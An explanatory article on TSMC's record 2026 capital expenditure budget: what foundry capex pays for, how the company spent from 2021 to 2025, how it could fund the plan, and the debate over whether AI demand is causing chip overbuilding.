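# TSMC's record $56 billion capital expenditure plan for 2026

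## What a chip foundry's capital spending pays for

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips other companies design. Its factories are called fabs. On 15 January 2026, TSMC said it expected to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year on fabs and equipment, more than in any earlier year. In July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion. This spending is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money a company spends on assets that will last for years.

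TSMC (2026) told its shareholders in June that it had made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Apple and Nvidia are among its largest customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Nvidia is the best-known designer of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Neither Nvidia nor its rival AMD owns any fabs. In *Foundry 2.0*, IDC analyst Zeng (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom as the AI customers behind the strong demand for the most advanced chipmaking.

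TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. Another research firm, Counterpoint Research, put TSMC's first-quarter share at 73%. Some estimates are much lower because they define the market more broadly. Zeng expects TSMC to have 44% of "Foundry 2.0" in 2026, a category that also includes packaging, testing and the output of companies that make their own chips, such as Intel.

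These shares cover every kind of chip. For AI chips, orders are better evidence. TrendForce reports that demand for AI server processors filled all of TSMC's capacity at two of its most advanced generations. C.C. Wei, the company's chairman and chief executive, had been checking that demand with the cloud providers, which run large data centers and buy the accelerators. An analyst asked him on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) whether a lack of electricity might hold data centers back, and he answered that the cloud providers had told him the bottleneck was silicon from TSMC. Accelerators nonetheless brought in only a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, while smartphone chips brought in 29%.

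TSMC's customers have alternatives. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) points out that Intel and Samsung both had chips of the newest generation on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first. Asked about Intel on the January call, Wei said that a customer needs two or three years to design a product for a new process and another one or two to bring it to full output. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is roughly right, a customer who decided in 2026 to leave would still depend on TSMC's fabs until about 2029, and TSMC is now building for that period.

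### Wafers, cleanrooms and nodes

Chips are made on wafers, silicon discs that in modern fabs measure 300 millimeters (12 inches) across and hold dozens or hundreds of chips each. Machines, which the industry calls tools, lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat these steps for many layers. Because chips differ in size, the industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month. Zeng gives TSMC's target for its 3-nanometer generation as 165,000 wafers per month. In 2025, TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15.0 million 12-inch wafers, up from 12.9 million in 2024.

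All this happens in a cleanroom, since a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. The strictest grade allows no more than 10 virus-sized particles in a cubic meter of air, and Quartz (2026) describes filters that often line the entire ceiling to meet this limit. In a typical Intel fab, three of the four levels hold the fans, pipes and power equipment that support the cleanroom.

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent ones, from older to newer, are N7, N5, N3 and N2, with A14 still in development. The numbers come from measurements in nanometers but no longer match the size of any particular part of the chip. N2 entered volume production at the end of 2025. TSMC keeps using old nodes after it introduces new ones. N6, a variant of N7, was in its sixth year of volume production in 2025, according to TSMC's annual report, and N5 still brought in 36% of wafer revenue that year,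 compared with 24% for N3.

Each new node costs more to equip. The consultancy BCG estimated in 2023 that the number of mask layers, the separate patterns a fab has to print, has historically grown by 5% to 15% with each major node. More layers require more process steps, so a fab needs more tools and a larger cleanroom to produce the same number of wafers. The tools also get more expensive. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said in January 2026 that capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more at N2 than at N3, and will cost more again at A14. So when capital spending rises by a third from one year to the next, it does not buy a third more wafer capacity. TSMC does not publish its cost per wafer of capacity, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of any spending increase goes to added capacity and how much to higher costs.

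### The building and the tools

In February 2026, TSMC's board released money for advanced chipmaking capacity, for capacity in packaging and older or specialized processes, and for building fabs with their "facility systems". These systems supply power, clean air, gases and very pure water. They make up close to two-thirds of the building's cost, according to an analysis by the newsletter *Construction Physics* that Quartz cites.

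The same analysis puts tools at 70% to 80% of the cost of a modern fab and the building at 20% to 30%. Lithography alone can take about a fifth of the total. The Dutch firm ASML charges about $380 million for each of its newest lithography machines, roughly double the price of the previous generation, and a fab needs several. The rest of the cost comes from the quantity of equipment. According to Semiconductor Digest, a very large fab may hold 2,000 tools in 40,000 square meters of cleanroom, with an average of 50 pipe and cable connections per tool.

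The split between construction and tools depends on where the fab is. Semiconductor Digest reports that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while tools cost about the same. For example, a fab that needed $2 billion of construction and $8 billion of tools in Taiwan would need $4 billion of construction in the United States, raising the total to $12 billion and construction's share from 20% to 33%. Construction makes up a similar share of Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, at $6 billion of $17 billion, or 35%.

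In TSMC's audited accounts for 2025, machinery made up about 82% of the original cost of property, plant and equipment in use at the end of the year. Buildings, including cleanrooms and electrical systems, made up about 16%. Land was 0.2%, partly because TSMC leases much of the land it uses. These percentages reflect decades of purchases, and a building can outlast several sets of machinery, so they probably overstate machinery's share of a new fab. The split was more even for additions during 2025, when TSMC added NT$248 billion (New Taiwan dollars) of buildings and NT$452 billion of machinery. Another NT$440 billion went into unfinished plant, which the accounts do not divide between buildings and machinery.

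Capex pays for the substation and the water plant, but the electricity and water are running costs, and large ones. TSMC used 25.55 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in Taiwan in 2024, about 9% of the island's consumption, according to Quartz. Capex also excludes wages, raw wafers and research.

### Budget, cash, depreciation and pledge

Four different sums go by the name of TSMC's "investment", and news reports often mix them up.

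The capital budget is the range in which management expects the year's capex to fall. TSMC announces this non-binding range in January and can change it at any later quarterly call. The same term is also used for the sums that TSMC's board approves every quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC approves US$31.38 billion capital budget for expansion* used it in May 2026 for a board approval of $31.28 billion, and also gave the yearly range of $52 billion to $56 billion. The board's approvals authorize spending on long-term capacity plans, and TSMC can spend the money in later years. EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026) puts the total of the year's four approvals at about $146.6 billion, more than twice the top of the year's budget even after it was raised.

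TSMC's capex figure counts the cash it pays builders and suppliers, which was $11.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 and $40.9 billion over the whole year. Payments follow invoices, so a quarter's figure can rise or fall without any change of plan. At the end of 2025 TSMC owed contractors and equipment suppliers NT$178 billion (between $5 billion and $6 billion), which will count as capex only when it pays. The $40.9 billion does not subtract government grants, which TSMC reports on a separate line. Governments gave it NT$76 billion toward its plant that year, about 6% of capex.

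Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life. No cash moves; the cash has already gone. TSMC writes off machinery in equal yearly parts over five years, cleanrooms and electrical systems over ten, and main buildings over twenty. It does not depreciate land. The charge starts only when an asset is ready for use. Suppose, then, that TSMC pays $10 billion for a set of tools during 2026, has them ready on 1 January 2027, and expects them to be worth nothing after five years:

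| Year | Cash paid | Depreciation charge | Value left in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $10 billion | none | $10 billion |
| 2027 | none | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| 2028 | none | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| 2029 | none | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 2030 | none | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 2031 | none | $2 billion | zero |

Spending $10 billion on tools in 2026 does not reduce that year's profit, but it adds a $2 billion depreciation charge in each of the next five years. An idle fab is so expensive because the charge applies whether or not the tools are used. From 2032, the tools carry no further charge, which is one reason old nodes can stay profitable if the tools still run and customers still want what they make. The same $10 billion spent on cleanrooms would cost $1 billion a year for ten years.

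In TSMC's accounts, depreciation lags far behind spending. In 2025 the company spent NT$1,272 billion on property, plant and equipment and charged NT$680 billion of depreciation, just over half as much. At the end of the year, about NT$1.5 trillion (around $48 billion) of plant was still under construction or installation, and TSMC had not yet begun depreciating it. In January, TSMC forecast that depreciation would rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, while the low end of its capex budget for the year was 27% above 2025 capex.

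An investment pledge, the loosest of the four, is a total for a site or a country over several years, with no fixed yearly schedule. TSMC's pledge for Arizona has reached $265 billion. Taiwan's economics ministry, which rules on the company's applications to invest abroad, approved $44 billion for the whole United States between December 2020 and September 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). Approved money has not necessarily been spent. Whatever TSMC spends in Arizona in a given year is already part of that year's capex, so adding the pledge to the capital budget counts the same money twice.

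### Capital intensity

A growing company would normally spend more each year, so the dollar figure alone does not tell how heavy the burden is. The usual measure is capital intensity, capex divided by revenue in the same year. TSMC had revenue of $122 billion in 2025:

$$\text{capital intensity} = \frac{\text{capex}}{\text{revenue}} = \frac{\$40.9\text{ billion}}{\$122\text{ billion}} \approx 34\%$$

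TSMC spent 34% of its revenue on builders and toolmakers, while depreciation in the same year came to about 18%. The gap is a rough sign that the company was adding plant much faster than it was writing off the plant it had.

Capital intensity needs careful interpretation because TSMC's 2025 revenue came from fabs it had paid for in earlier years, while much of its 2025 capex went into fabs that had not yet sold a wafer. The ratio can therefore rise because a company is building ahead of demand it correctly foresees, or because sales have slumped while construction spending continues. It can also fall during a spending boom if revenue grows faster than capex.

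## TSMC's capital spending from 2021 to 2025

TSMC's capex totaled $167 billion from 2021 to 2025. Annual capex more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, fell by about a sixth in 2023, stayed flat in 2024 and passed its 2022 peak in 2025. The table starts with 2020, the year before the increase.

| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Capital intensity | Record capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
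| 2020 | 17.2 | 45.5 | 38% | (starting year) |
| 2021 | 30.0 | 56.8 | 53% | yes |
| 2022 | 36.3 | 75.9 | 48% | yes |
| 2023 | about 30.3 | 69.3 | 44% | no |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 90 | 33% | no |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122 | 34% | yes |

Some of these figures are calculated from other reported numbers. The industry blog SemiWiki gives revenue of $34.6 billion for 2019 and $56.8 billion for 2021. Applying the 31.4% growth that Huang reported on TSMC's *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021) to the 2019 figure gives revenue for 2020. For 2022, revenue comes from SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Says They Will Sidestep The Recession* and capex from TelecomLead's *TSMC plans capital expenditure of $32-36 bn for 2023*. The 2023 capex is a three-year total of $101 billion minus the 2024 and 2025 figures. Dividing the operating profit by the operating margin in TSMC's *Quarterly Management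 Report* (2024) gives the revenue for that year.

In January 2021, Huang described a capital intensity (capex divided by revenue) in the mid-30s percent range as TSMC's long-term norm. Capital intensity was far above that level in 2021 and 2022. It was close to the norm in 2025, despite record capex of $40.9 billion, because revenue had grown so much.

### The $100 billion plan

TSMC entered 2021 with its fabs almost full. Huang set the year's capex budget at $25 billion to $28 billion, at least 45% more than the company had spent in 2020. He justified the increase by pointing to 2010 to 2014, when TSMC tripled its capex compared with the preceding years and spent 38% to 50% of its revenue on it. Revenue grew by about 15% a year from 2010 to 2015. He argued that 5G phones and high-performance computing (HPC, TSMC's category for processors in data centers, PCs and similar machines) were starting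 another such period.

On 1 April 2021 the company announced that it would invest about $100 billion over three years. The immediate cause was a worldwide chip shortage. The pandemic had raised demand for electronics. Carmakers had cut their chip orders for most of 2020, and when their sales recovered late in the year, other customers had already taken much of the capacity. Wei wrote to clients that TSMC's fabs had run at "over 100 percent utilization" for a year, according to SVMI's *TSMC reports sales rise, extending run of record quarters*. Taipei Times' *TSMC announces US$100bn plan for R&D and expansion* (2021) called a plan of this length rare and described it as an attempt to calm panicking customers.

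The announcement mentioned research as well as new capacity, so analysts were unsure what the $100 billion covered. Two weeks later, Huang said on the earnings call that all of it was capex, starting with $30 billion in 2021 (AllMind, *TSM Q1 2021 Earnings Call*). TSMC raised that year's budget to match (TSMC, 2021).

When an analyst asked what this meant for capital intensity, Huang suggested calculating it from the company's forecast that revenue would grow by 10% to 15% a year. If revenue grew at that rate from its 2020 level, it would total $166 billion to $182 billion over the three years. Capex of $100 billion would be 55% to 60% of that total, a higher share than in any year of the 2010–2014 expansion.

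The shortage risked inflating orders, because customers who fear getting too few chips ask for more than they need and stockpile what they get. Wei said on the April call that he could not rule out "an inventory correction or overbooking", though he expected the underlying demand to last. He also expected almost all customers to hold larger stocks than usual because of the pandemic and geopolitical tension. SemiWiki (2021) suspected that the rebound already included some panic buying. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), management forecast tight capacity into 2022 and a further build-up of customers' inventories. TSMC could see that customers were stockpiling, but it had no reliable way to tell how many of its orders came from it.

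### The 2022 cut and the 2023 downturn

In January 2022, TSMC set a budget of $40 billion to $44 billion for the year. This put it slightly ahead of its three-year plan, since only $26 billion to $30 billion would be left to spend in 2023, though IANS's *TSMC to invest record $44 bn on chip capacity expansion in 2022* (2022) cited Nikkei Asia's view that the budget kept the plan on track.

That budget lasted about six months. In July management said capex would come in near the bottom of the range, and in October, on TSMC's *Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022), Huang cut the figure to about $36 billion. He attributed half of the change to a weaker medium-term outlook and half to late deliveries of tools. Measured from the bottom of the old range, TSMC therefore chose to cut only about $2 billion, and the late deliveries accounted for a similar amount.

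The weakness was concentrated in N7 and N6, which had idle capacity because phone and PC sales had softened and some customers had delayed their products. Wei called the problem cyclical and expected demand for both nodes to pick up in the second half of 2023. JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan reminded him that an earlier node, 28-nanometer, had stayed underused for much longer. Meanwhile, TSMC could not meet demand for N3 wafers, partly because of late tool deliveries.

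Wei still expected growth in 2023. But customers' inventories kept rising through the end of 2022, to a much higher level than TSMC had forecast, he said in April on the *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023). He now predicted that revenue would fall by a low to mid-single-digit percentage in US dollars. It fell by about 9% in US dollars, but by only 4.5% in New Taiwan dollars because that currency had weakened.

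Wafer shipments fell much further, from 15.3 million in 2022 to 12.0 million in 2023, or 21%. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 62.2% in the fourth quarter of 2022 to 56.3% in the first quarter of 2023, and Huang named lower use of the fabs as a main reason. With the fabs less busy, depreciation was spread over fewer wafers. Operating margin fell from 49.5% in 2022 to 42.6% in 2023. The start-up of N3 and higher electricity prices also hurt margins that year. TSMC remained very profitable, but a similar drop in shipments could have caused a loss at a company with thinner margins.

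In January 2023, TSMC set its capital budget for the year at $32 billion to $36 billion, though it already expected weak demand (TSMC, 2023). It still spent $9.9 billion in the first quarter, more than in the third quarter of 2022, even though revenue fell 16% from the previous quarter. Spending then averaged only about $6.8 billion a quarter for the rest of the year. For the second year in a row, annual spending was below the bottom of the range first announced.

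TSMC spent about $96 billion from 2021 to 2023, 4% less than the $100 billion it had planned. This figure is its five-year total minus spending in 2024 and 2025. SemiWiki had predicted that TSMC would exceed the plan, arguing that the company is conservative with its numbers. The $4 billion shortfall is close to the amount by which 2022 capital spending fell below its original range.

Revenue, by contrast, grew by about 15% a year from 2020 to 2023 despite the slump, reaching the top of the range forecast for the plan. Capital spending from 2021 to 2023 was 48% of revenue, well below the 55% to 60% implied by Huang's figures. From 2020 to 2025, revenue grew by an average of nearly 22% a year. Huang had said in 2021 that most of the money would go to advanced and specialty technologies, "especially 5 and 3 nanometers", and in 2025 N5 and N3 accounted for 60% of wafer revenue.

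After TSMC made its 2021 plan, its largest source of revenue shifted from smartphones to HPC. Smartphones fell from 48% of revenue in 2020 to 29% in 2025, while HPC rose from 33% to 58%. TSMC looks to have been about right on the total in its plan, but too optimistic about how smoothly demand would arrive. This matters for judging later budgets because a one-year downturn, though it can be expensive, is weak evidence that a foundry has built too much for the decade.

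### Flat spending while AI demand rose

On the April 2023 call, Wei mentioned that TSMC had "recently observed incremental upside in AI-related demand". This helped a little in a bad quarter, because the new orders were reducing customers' inventories. TSMC's revenue rose by 76% over the next two years, but its capex in 2024 was slightly lower than in 2023.

Unused capacity probably explains much of this. TSMC shipped 12.9 million wafers in 2024, still 2.4 million fewer than in 2022. Some of the unused capacity was unsuitable for AI, since accelerators need recent nodes and the least-used lines in 2022 were at N7. But TSMC can move some capacity between neighboring nodes, and it later converted part of its N5 capacity to N3, which customers wanted, without needing a new building.

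The growth also came from more valuable wafers. Dividing total revenue by shipments gives about $5,000 per wafer in 2022 and $8,100 in 2025:

$$\frac{\$75.9\text{ billion}}{15.3\text{ million}} \approx \$5{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{\$122\text{ billion}}{15.0\text{ million}} \approx \$8{,}100$$

This measure is crude because revenue includes packaging and other services, and because it doesn't distinguish higher prices from a shift toward newer nodes. Still, TSMC's revenue was 61% higher in 2025 than in 2022 even though it shipped slightly fewer wafers, so revenue growth alone would have overstated its need for fabs.

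AI accelerators were also still a modest share of TSMC's revenue. Analysts on TSMC's calls put them at a mid-teens percentage in 2024, which would be around $13 billion, and the high-teens share in 2025 comes to perhaps $22 billion. That growth was fast, but it accounted for only about a quarter of the $32 billion increase in TSMC's revenue in 2025.

Caution must have played a part too. In October 2022 and again in April 2023, Huang promised to "tighten up" capital spending where appropriate. Since TSMC spends ahead of the growth it expects, its spending in 2023 and 2024 depended partly on forecasts made while customers were cutting orders. Huang had said in 2021 that capital intensity would eventually return to the mid-30s, and two years of flat capex and rising revenue brought it there.

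### The 2025 budget

TSMC's budget for 2025 was $38 billion to $42 billion, 28% to 41% more than it spent in 2024. In October, Huang narrowed the range to $40 billion to $42 billion on TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), citing continued strong demand for AI chips. The company spent $9.7 billion in the third quarter and more in the fourth, bringing the year's total to $40.9 billion. That total was within both the original and narrowed ranges, whereas capex had exceeded the first range in 2021 and fallen below it in 2022 and 2023.

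On the October call, Wei said that AI demand was stronger than it had been three months earlier and called the numbers "insane". Capacity for everything related to AI was "very tight", both for making chips and for packaging them. To narrow the gap between demand and supply, TSMC planned to get more N3 output from existing fabs and to use new buildings for N2. The shortage was in the newest nodes and in packaging. Across all nodes, TSMC had capacity for more than 17 million wafers in 2025 and shipped 15.0 million. There had been a similar split in 2022, when N3 was short while N7 was partly idle.

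Hariharan asked why spending had not risen more. He said TSMC had raised capex sharply ahead of growth in past cycles, but this time revenue had grown 50% from its 2022 peak and capex only about 10%. (The full-year figures turned out to be 61% and 13%.) Huang answered that revenue should grow faster than capex "if we do our job right". That makes sense as a financial goal, but it doesn't address whether TSMC could have sold more chips in 2025 if it had spent more in 2023 and 2024. Wei's account of the shortage suggests that it could have.

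UBS's Sunny Lin raised the opposite risk, that demand from AI data centers might be harder to forecast than demand for phones or PCs. Wei agreed that an accurate forecast was very hard at such an early stage. He said TSMC had previously relied on its direct customers and its own studies, but now talked to its customers' customers and looked at how they used AI in products such as search engines and social media. This is an improvement on 2021, when the direct customers were stockpiling, but a cloud provider may also be wrong about its own future needs. Asked whether customers were building up stocks of consumer chips in advance, Wei said that inventory had returned to a healthy seasonal level.

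Huang gave no figure for 2026. He said that the year looked healthy and that TSMC would continue to invest, but that capex at a company of its size was "unlikely to suddenly grow up significantly in any given year". Three months later he announced a planned increase in capex of more than a quarter.

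## The January 2026 budget and the fear of overbuilding

On 15 January 2026, TSMC set its capital budget for the year at $52 billion to $56 billion, 27% to 37% more than it spent in 2025. Analysts polled by Visible Alpha had expected $46 billion, according to RTÉ's *ASML tops $500 billion market cap as TSMC plans to spend more*.

TSMC's US-listed shares rose 4.4% that day, and its equipment suppliers gained more. ASML rose 5.4%, Applied Materials 5.7% and KLA 7.7% (Newsday, 2026). The next day TSMC's Taipei shares rose almost 3% to a record NT$1,740 (Focus Taiwan, *Taiex up almost 2% as TSMC boosted by strong results*, 2026).

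The budget was only part of the news. TSMC also announced a quarterly profit of NT$506 billion, above the NT$478 billion forecast cited in RTÉ's *TSMC smashes forecasts with record profit, flags more US factories*. Taiwan and the United States had just agreed to cut the US tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. *Stock Market Update* noted that two brokers had upgraded KLA that day. Still, the toolmakers' gains are easy to explain, since much of TSMC's capex becomes their revenue. Capex is cash that TSMC's own shareholders don't receive, at least for now, yet they seem to have read the budget as good news about demand.

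### The growth forecasts behind the budget

TSMC expected its revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026, measured in US dollars, about twice the 14% it forecast for the wider "Foundry 2.0" industry. It also forecast that from 2024 to 2029, its total revenue would grow by nearly 25% a year and its revenue from AI accelerators by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year.

Growth of 25% a year would triple TSMC's revenue, from $90 billion in 2024 to about $275 billion in 2029. Revenue had already grown 36% in 2025, so if it grew 30% in 2026, it would need to grow about 20% a year from 2027 to 2029 to reach that total.

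The much bolder accelerator forecast implies that revenue from these chips will grow nine- or tenfold, from an estimated $13 billion in 2024 to roughly $120 billion to $130 billion in 2029. Accelerators would then bring in a little under half of TSMC's revenue, and revenue from everything else would still have to double. Some of that other revenue depends on AI too. Wei pointed out on the January call that AI data centers need networking chips, which analysts tend to count as non-AI business. A fall in AI spending would therefore reduce more than TSMC's accelerator sales.

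With 30% growth, revenue in 2026 would be about $159 billion, which gives the capital intensity implied by the budget:

$$\frac{\$52\text{ billion}}{\$159\text{ billion}} \approx 33\% \qquad\qquad \frac{\$56\text{ billion}}{\$159\text{ billion}} \approx 35\%$$

On unrounded figures, capital intensity in 2025 was 33.4%. So a record budget left it almost unchanged, and far below the 53% of 2021. By this measure the plan was fairly cautious, provided the revenue arrived:

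| Revenue growth in 2026 | Revenue | Intensity at $52 billion | Intensity at $56 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $159 billion | 33% | 35% |
| 15% | $141 billion | 37% | 40% |
| none | $122 billion | 42% | 46% |

Without revenue growth, capital intensity would have been about the same as in the 2023 downturn. Flat revenue was unlikely in 2026 because customers wanted more advanced chips than TSMC could make. The risk was greater in 2028 and 2029, when Wei expected the new spending to add significant capacity.

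### How TSMC could pay

TSMC ended 2025 with $98 billion in cash and marketable securities. Its operations generated NT$2.3 trillion during the year, and it spent NT$1.3 trillion of that on capex. TSMC's *Consolidated Condensed Balance Sheet* (2026) also lists $27 billion of long-term bonds and $4 billion of bonds and bank loans due within a year, which together equal about a third of its cash and securities.

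A simple test assumes that TSMC spent the full $56 billion in 2026 while its operations generated no more cash than in 2025. It had also promised shareholders at least NT$23 a share in dividends for 2026, or about $19 billion in total.

| | 2025, actual | 2026, with no growth in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $73.1 billion | $73.1 billion |
| Capex | $40.9 billion | $56 billion |
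| Dividends | $15.0 billion | about $19 billion |
| Left over | $17.2 billion | about –$2 billion |

Even then, TSMC would have had to draw only about $2 billion from its reserves. It could afford the plan without new borrowing, so the open question was what return the money would earn.

Huang gave long-term targets of a gross margin of 56% or higher and a return on equity (net profit divided by shareholders' equity) in the high twenties. Both apply "through the cycle", meaning across good and bad years together. TSMC exceeded both in 2025, with a gross margin of 59.9% and a return on equity of 35.4%, so the targets left room for some weaker years. In the second quarter of 2026 the gross margin reached 67.7%, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July call.

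An analyst asked in January how much of TSMC's profitability came from raising prices. Huang answered that in recent years price increases had only just covered the rising cost of tools, materials and labor. He attributed higher profits to keeping fabs full, getting more wafers out of them, and shifting capacity between nodes. If he is right, TSMC's margins are especially vulnerable to overbuilding, because idle capacity would undo the gains from keeping fabs full.

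### The case that the industry was overbuilding

Investors were already uneasy before the announcement. *TSMC Ends 2025 With a Bang as AI Keeps Boosting Profits* (Qin, 2026) described growing fears of overspending and an AI bubble. In January, Malcolm Penn, the founder of the research firm Future Horizons, said of the industry's capex, "It looks like a capacity bubble" (Flaherty, *Warning signs for semiconductor market in AI boom*). He feared that if AI spending collapsed, the excess capacity in the most advanced chips would be painful.

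His argument starts from prices. Chip sales grew 22% in 2025, but mainly because the average chip cost more. The number of chips shipped in November was still below its 2022 peak, according to *Semiconductor Market Update January 2026 Future Horizons*, a summary of Penn's 21 January briefing (Nenni, 2026). High prices encourage companies to build, and the new capacity eventually pushes prices down. Much of the rise in TSMC's revenue per wafer since 2022, however, came from a shift to newer nodes, whose wafers cost more to make and do more for the customer. That part of the increase should last longer than a price spike caused by a shortage.

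Penn also doubted that the buyers of AI chips could keep buying. He said that AI investment was in the trillions of dollars and the return in the "millions", and he didn't expect the first really successful AI application until about 2030. "Millions" understates the return, but the problem is real. He estimated that an AI chip is practically worthless after four years, so its owner has to earn the money back within that time or has little reason to buy another.

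Future Horizons put the chip industry's capex at 17.1% of sales, compared with a long-term safe level of 14%, SemiWiki reported in December 2025. The industry has overbuilt before. In 1985 it had five times as many fabs as it needed for DRAM, a type of memory chip, and most of them had opened that year, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* (2026). Companies order fabs when chips are scarce, and the fabs open together a few years later, whether or not the demand is still there.

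Finally, a foundry's depreciation continues even when orders fall. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, a January newsletter essay, argues that this makes a foundry riskier than almost any other business, because large profits can "easily flip" to large losses, followed by years of weak prices.

These points make a serious case, but it applies less well to TSMC than to the industry as a whole. In his briefing, Penn called spending on the most advanced chips defensible and named China as the main overspender, with 37% of the world's chip capex in 2025, much of it on older nodes. The 14% benchmark is also an industry average, and TSMC has long spent a much higher share of its revenue. The comparison with 1985 has limits too, because overbuilding is most likely when many manufacturers each build for the same customers. TSMC takes more than 70% of foundry revenue and sees most of the orders for advanced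 chips itself, so it is less likely to be surprised by a rival's new fab, though it could still misjudge its customers.

The danger of outright losses also looks smaller than Stratechery suggests. TSMC's costs in 2025 were about $60 billion, including $22 billion of depreciation and amortization (the equivalent charge for assets such as licenses). If that charge doubled while revenue and other costs stayed at their 2025 levels, TSMC's operating margin would fall from 51% to 33%. Revenue would then have to fall by a third, with no cost savings, before the company made an operating loss. Overbuilding could ruin the return on several years of investment, but only an extraordinary slump would threaten TSMC's survival.

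Other forecasters were far more optimistic than Penn. Ben Bajarin of Creative Strategies described the AI build-out as a "giga cycle", larger than any previous expansion in the industry. The research firm Omdia expected chip sales to grow 30.7% in 2026, but only 8% excluding memory and logic chips, so its forecast also depended heavily on AI.

So far the optimists have been closer. Penn's forecast of 12% growth in chip sales for 2026, or 18% at best, now looks badly wrong. March sales were 88.1% higher than a year earlier, according to *The Semiconductor Growth Numbers are Insane but the Real World Doesn’t Tally!* (Penn, 2026). Penn still considered the market fragile, according to *Today’s chip boom won’t last* (van Gerven, 2026). Strong sales in 2026 don't show whether there will be too many fabs in 2028, and one would also expect a boom of this size before a bust.

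There can be an AI bubble even if AI is useful. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* says there is one, but compares it to the railroad and internet bubbles, which formed around technologies of lasting value. TSMC could be right about AI and still build several years too early.

### What Wei asked the cloud providers

On the January call, JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan raised the fear of a bubble. Wei replied that he was "also very nervous about it" and that it would be "a big disaster" if TSMC did not invest carefully. He had therefore spent three or four months asking customers and then the cloud providers, "all of them", whether their demand was real.

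The cloud providers showed Wei evidence that AI was helping their businesses grow and improving their financial returns. One told him that AI had helped its social media service attract more users. Wei also checked the cloud providers' finances and found them "very rich", richer than TSMC. He checked the supply of other things data centers need, including turbines for power, server racks and cooling systems, and found no shortage that would hold back chip orders. He added that AI had raised productivity in TSMC's own fabs by 1% or 2%.

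These checks address part of the worry. The large cloud providers could overstate their plans more easily than their ability to pay for them, because they publish audited accounts. Their private answers also matched what they told investors. Stratechery quotes executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta saying on their latest earnings calls that they could use or sell more computing capacity than they had.

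It was also sensible for Wei to go past TSMC's direct customers and speak to the cloud providers, because orders can become distorted as they move up a supply chain. If each company orders a little extra for safety, a small change in final demand becomes a large swing for the supplier at the far end. This is called the bullwhip effect. Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the 2008 housing collapse, argues that it was happening in Nvidia's supply chain (Burry, 2026). He had already called the AI boom a "glorious folly" in November, according to Fortune (2025). Speaking to the cloud providers bypassed one layer of possible distortion, but they buy chips partly to rent them out, so their own forecasts depend on what other businesses and consumers will pay for AI.

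The bigger difficulty is that the cloud providers wanted TSMC to build more. They lose sales if it builds too little, but if it builds too much, they get plentiful chips, probably at better prices, while TSMC is left with the idle fabs. This can bias even honest answers, because the cloud providers lose little by being too optimistic. Asking all of them helps less than it seems, because they compete for many of the same users and each may be counting on winning. Stratechery similarly argues that cloud providers who press TSMC to expand are asking it to take on a risk they would otherwise carry themselves.

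Binding orders or advance payments would be much stronger evidence. One reply to Nenni's post asserts that TSMC wouldn't build fabs without first having both, but it cites no contract, and TSMC's executives described no such commitments on the January call.

A customer's wealth is also an imperfect guide to future demand, because a customer that can afford the chips it has ordered can still stop ordering at any time. Some of the demand comes from companies with weaker finances than the big cloud providers. theCUBE Research calls the Stargate data centers that Oracle and OpenAI are building the clearest case of spending commitments running ahead of actual use and cash flow. It expects the bubble to pop if the chip shortage ends before use and cash flow catch up. Nearly every buyer looks eager while chips are scarce, so the strength of demand will be easier to judge once supply is plentiful.

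Asked whether the industry could have three, four or five good years in a row, Wei said, "I do not know", though AI demand looked "endless" to him. Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked what TSMC had assumed in its accelerator forecast about the number of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and about the electric power of the data centers its chips would fill. Wei gave neither figure. He said each generation of chips did so much more work than the last that he had lost track. That is a fair point, but without the figures outsiders couldn't check the forecast against actual use of AI.

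### The missing three-year figure

Lu also recalled TSMC's 2021 plan to spend $100 billion over three years. He said demand was now even stronger and asked whether the company could spend $200 billion over the next three years. Huang would not give a number. He repeated that TSMC had spent $101 billion in the previous three years and that spending in the next three would be "significantly higher".

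This promised little beyond the budget for 2026. If TSMC spent $54 billion, the middle of its 2026 range, in each of the three years, the total would be $162 billion, or 60% higher. Lu's figure was quite plausible on TSMC's own forecasts. Revenue would need to grow by 20% a year after 2026 to meet them, and if capex grew from $54 billion at the same rate, it would total $197 billion over three years. Huang had said in October that he wanted revenue to grow faster than capex, which would make the total smaller.

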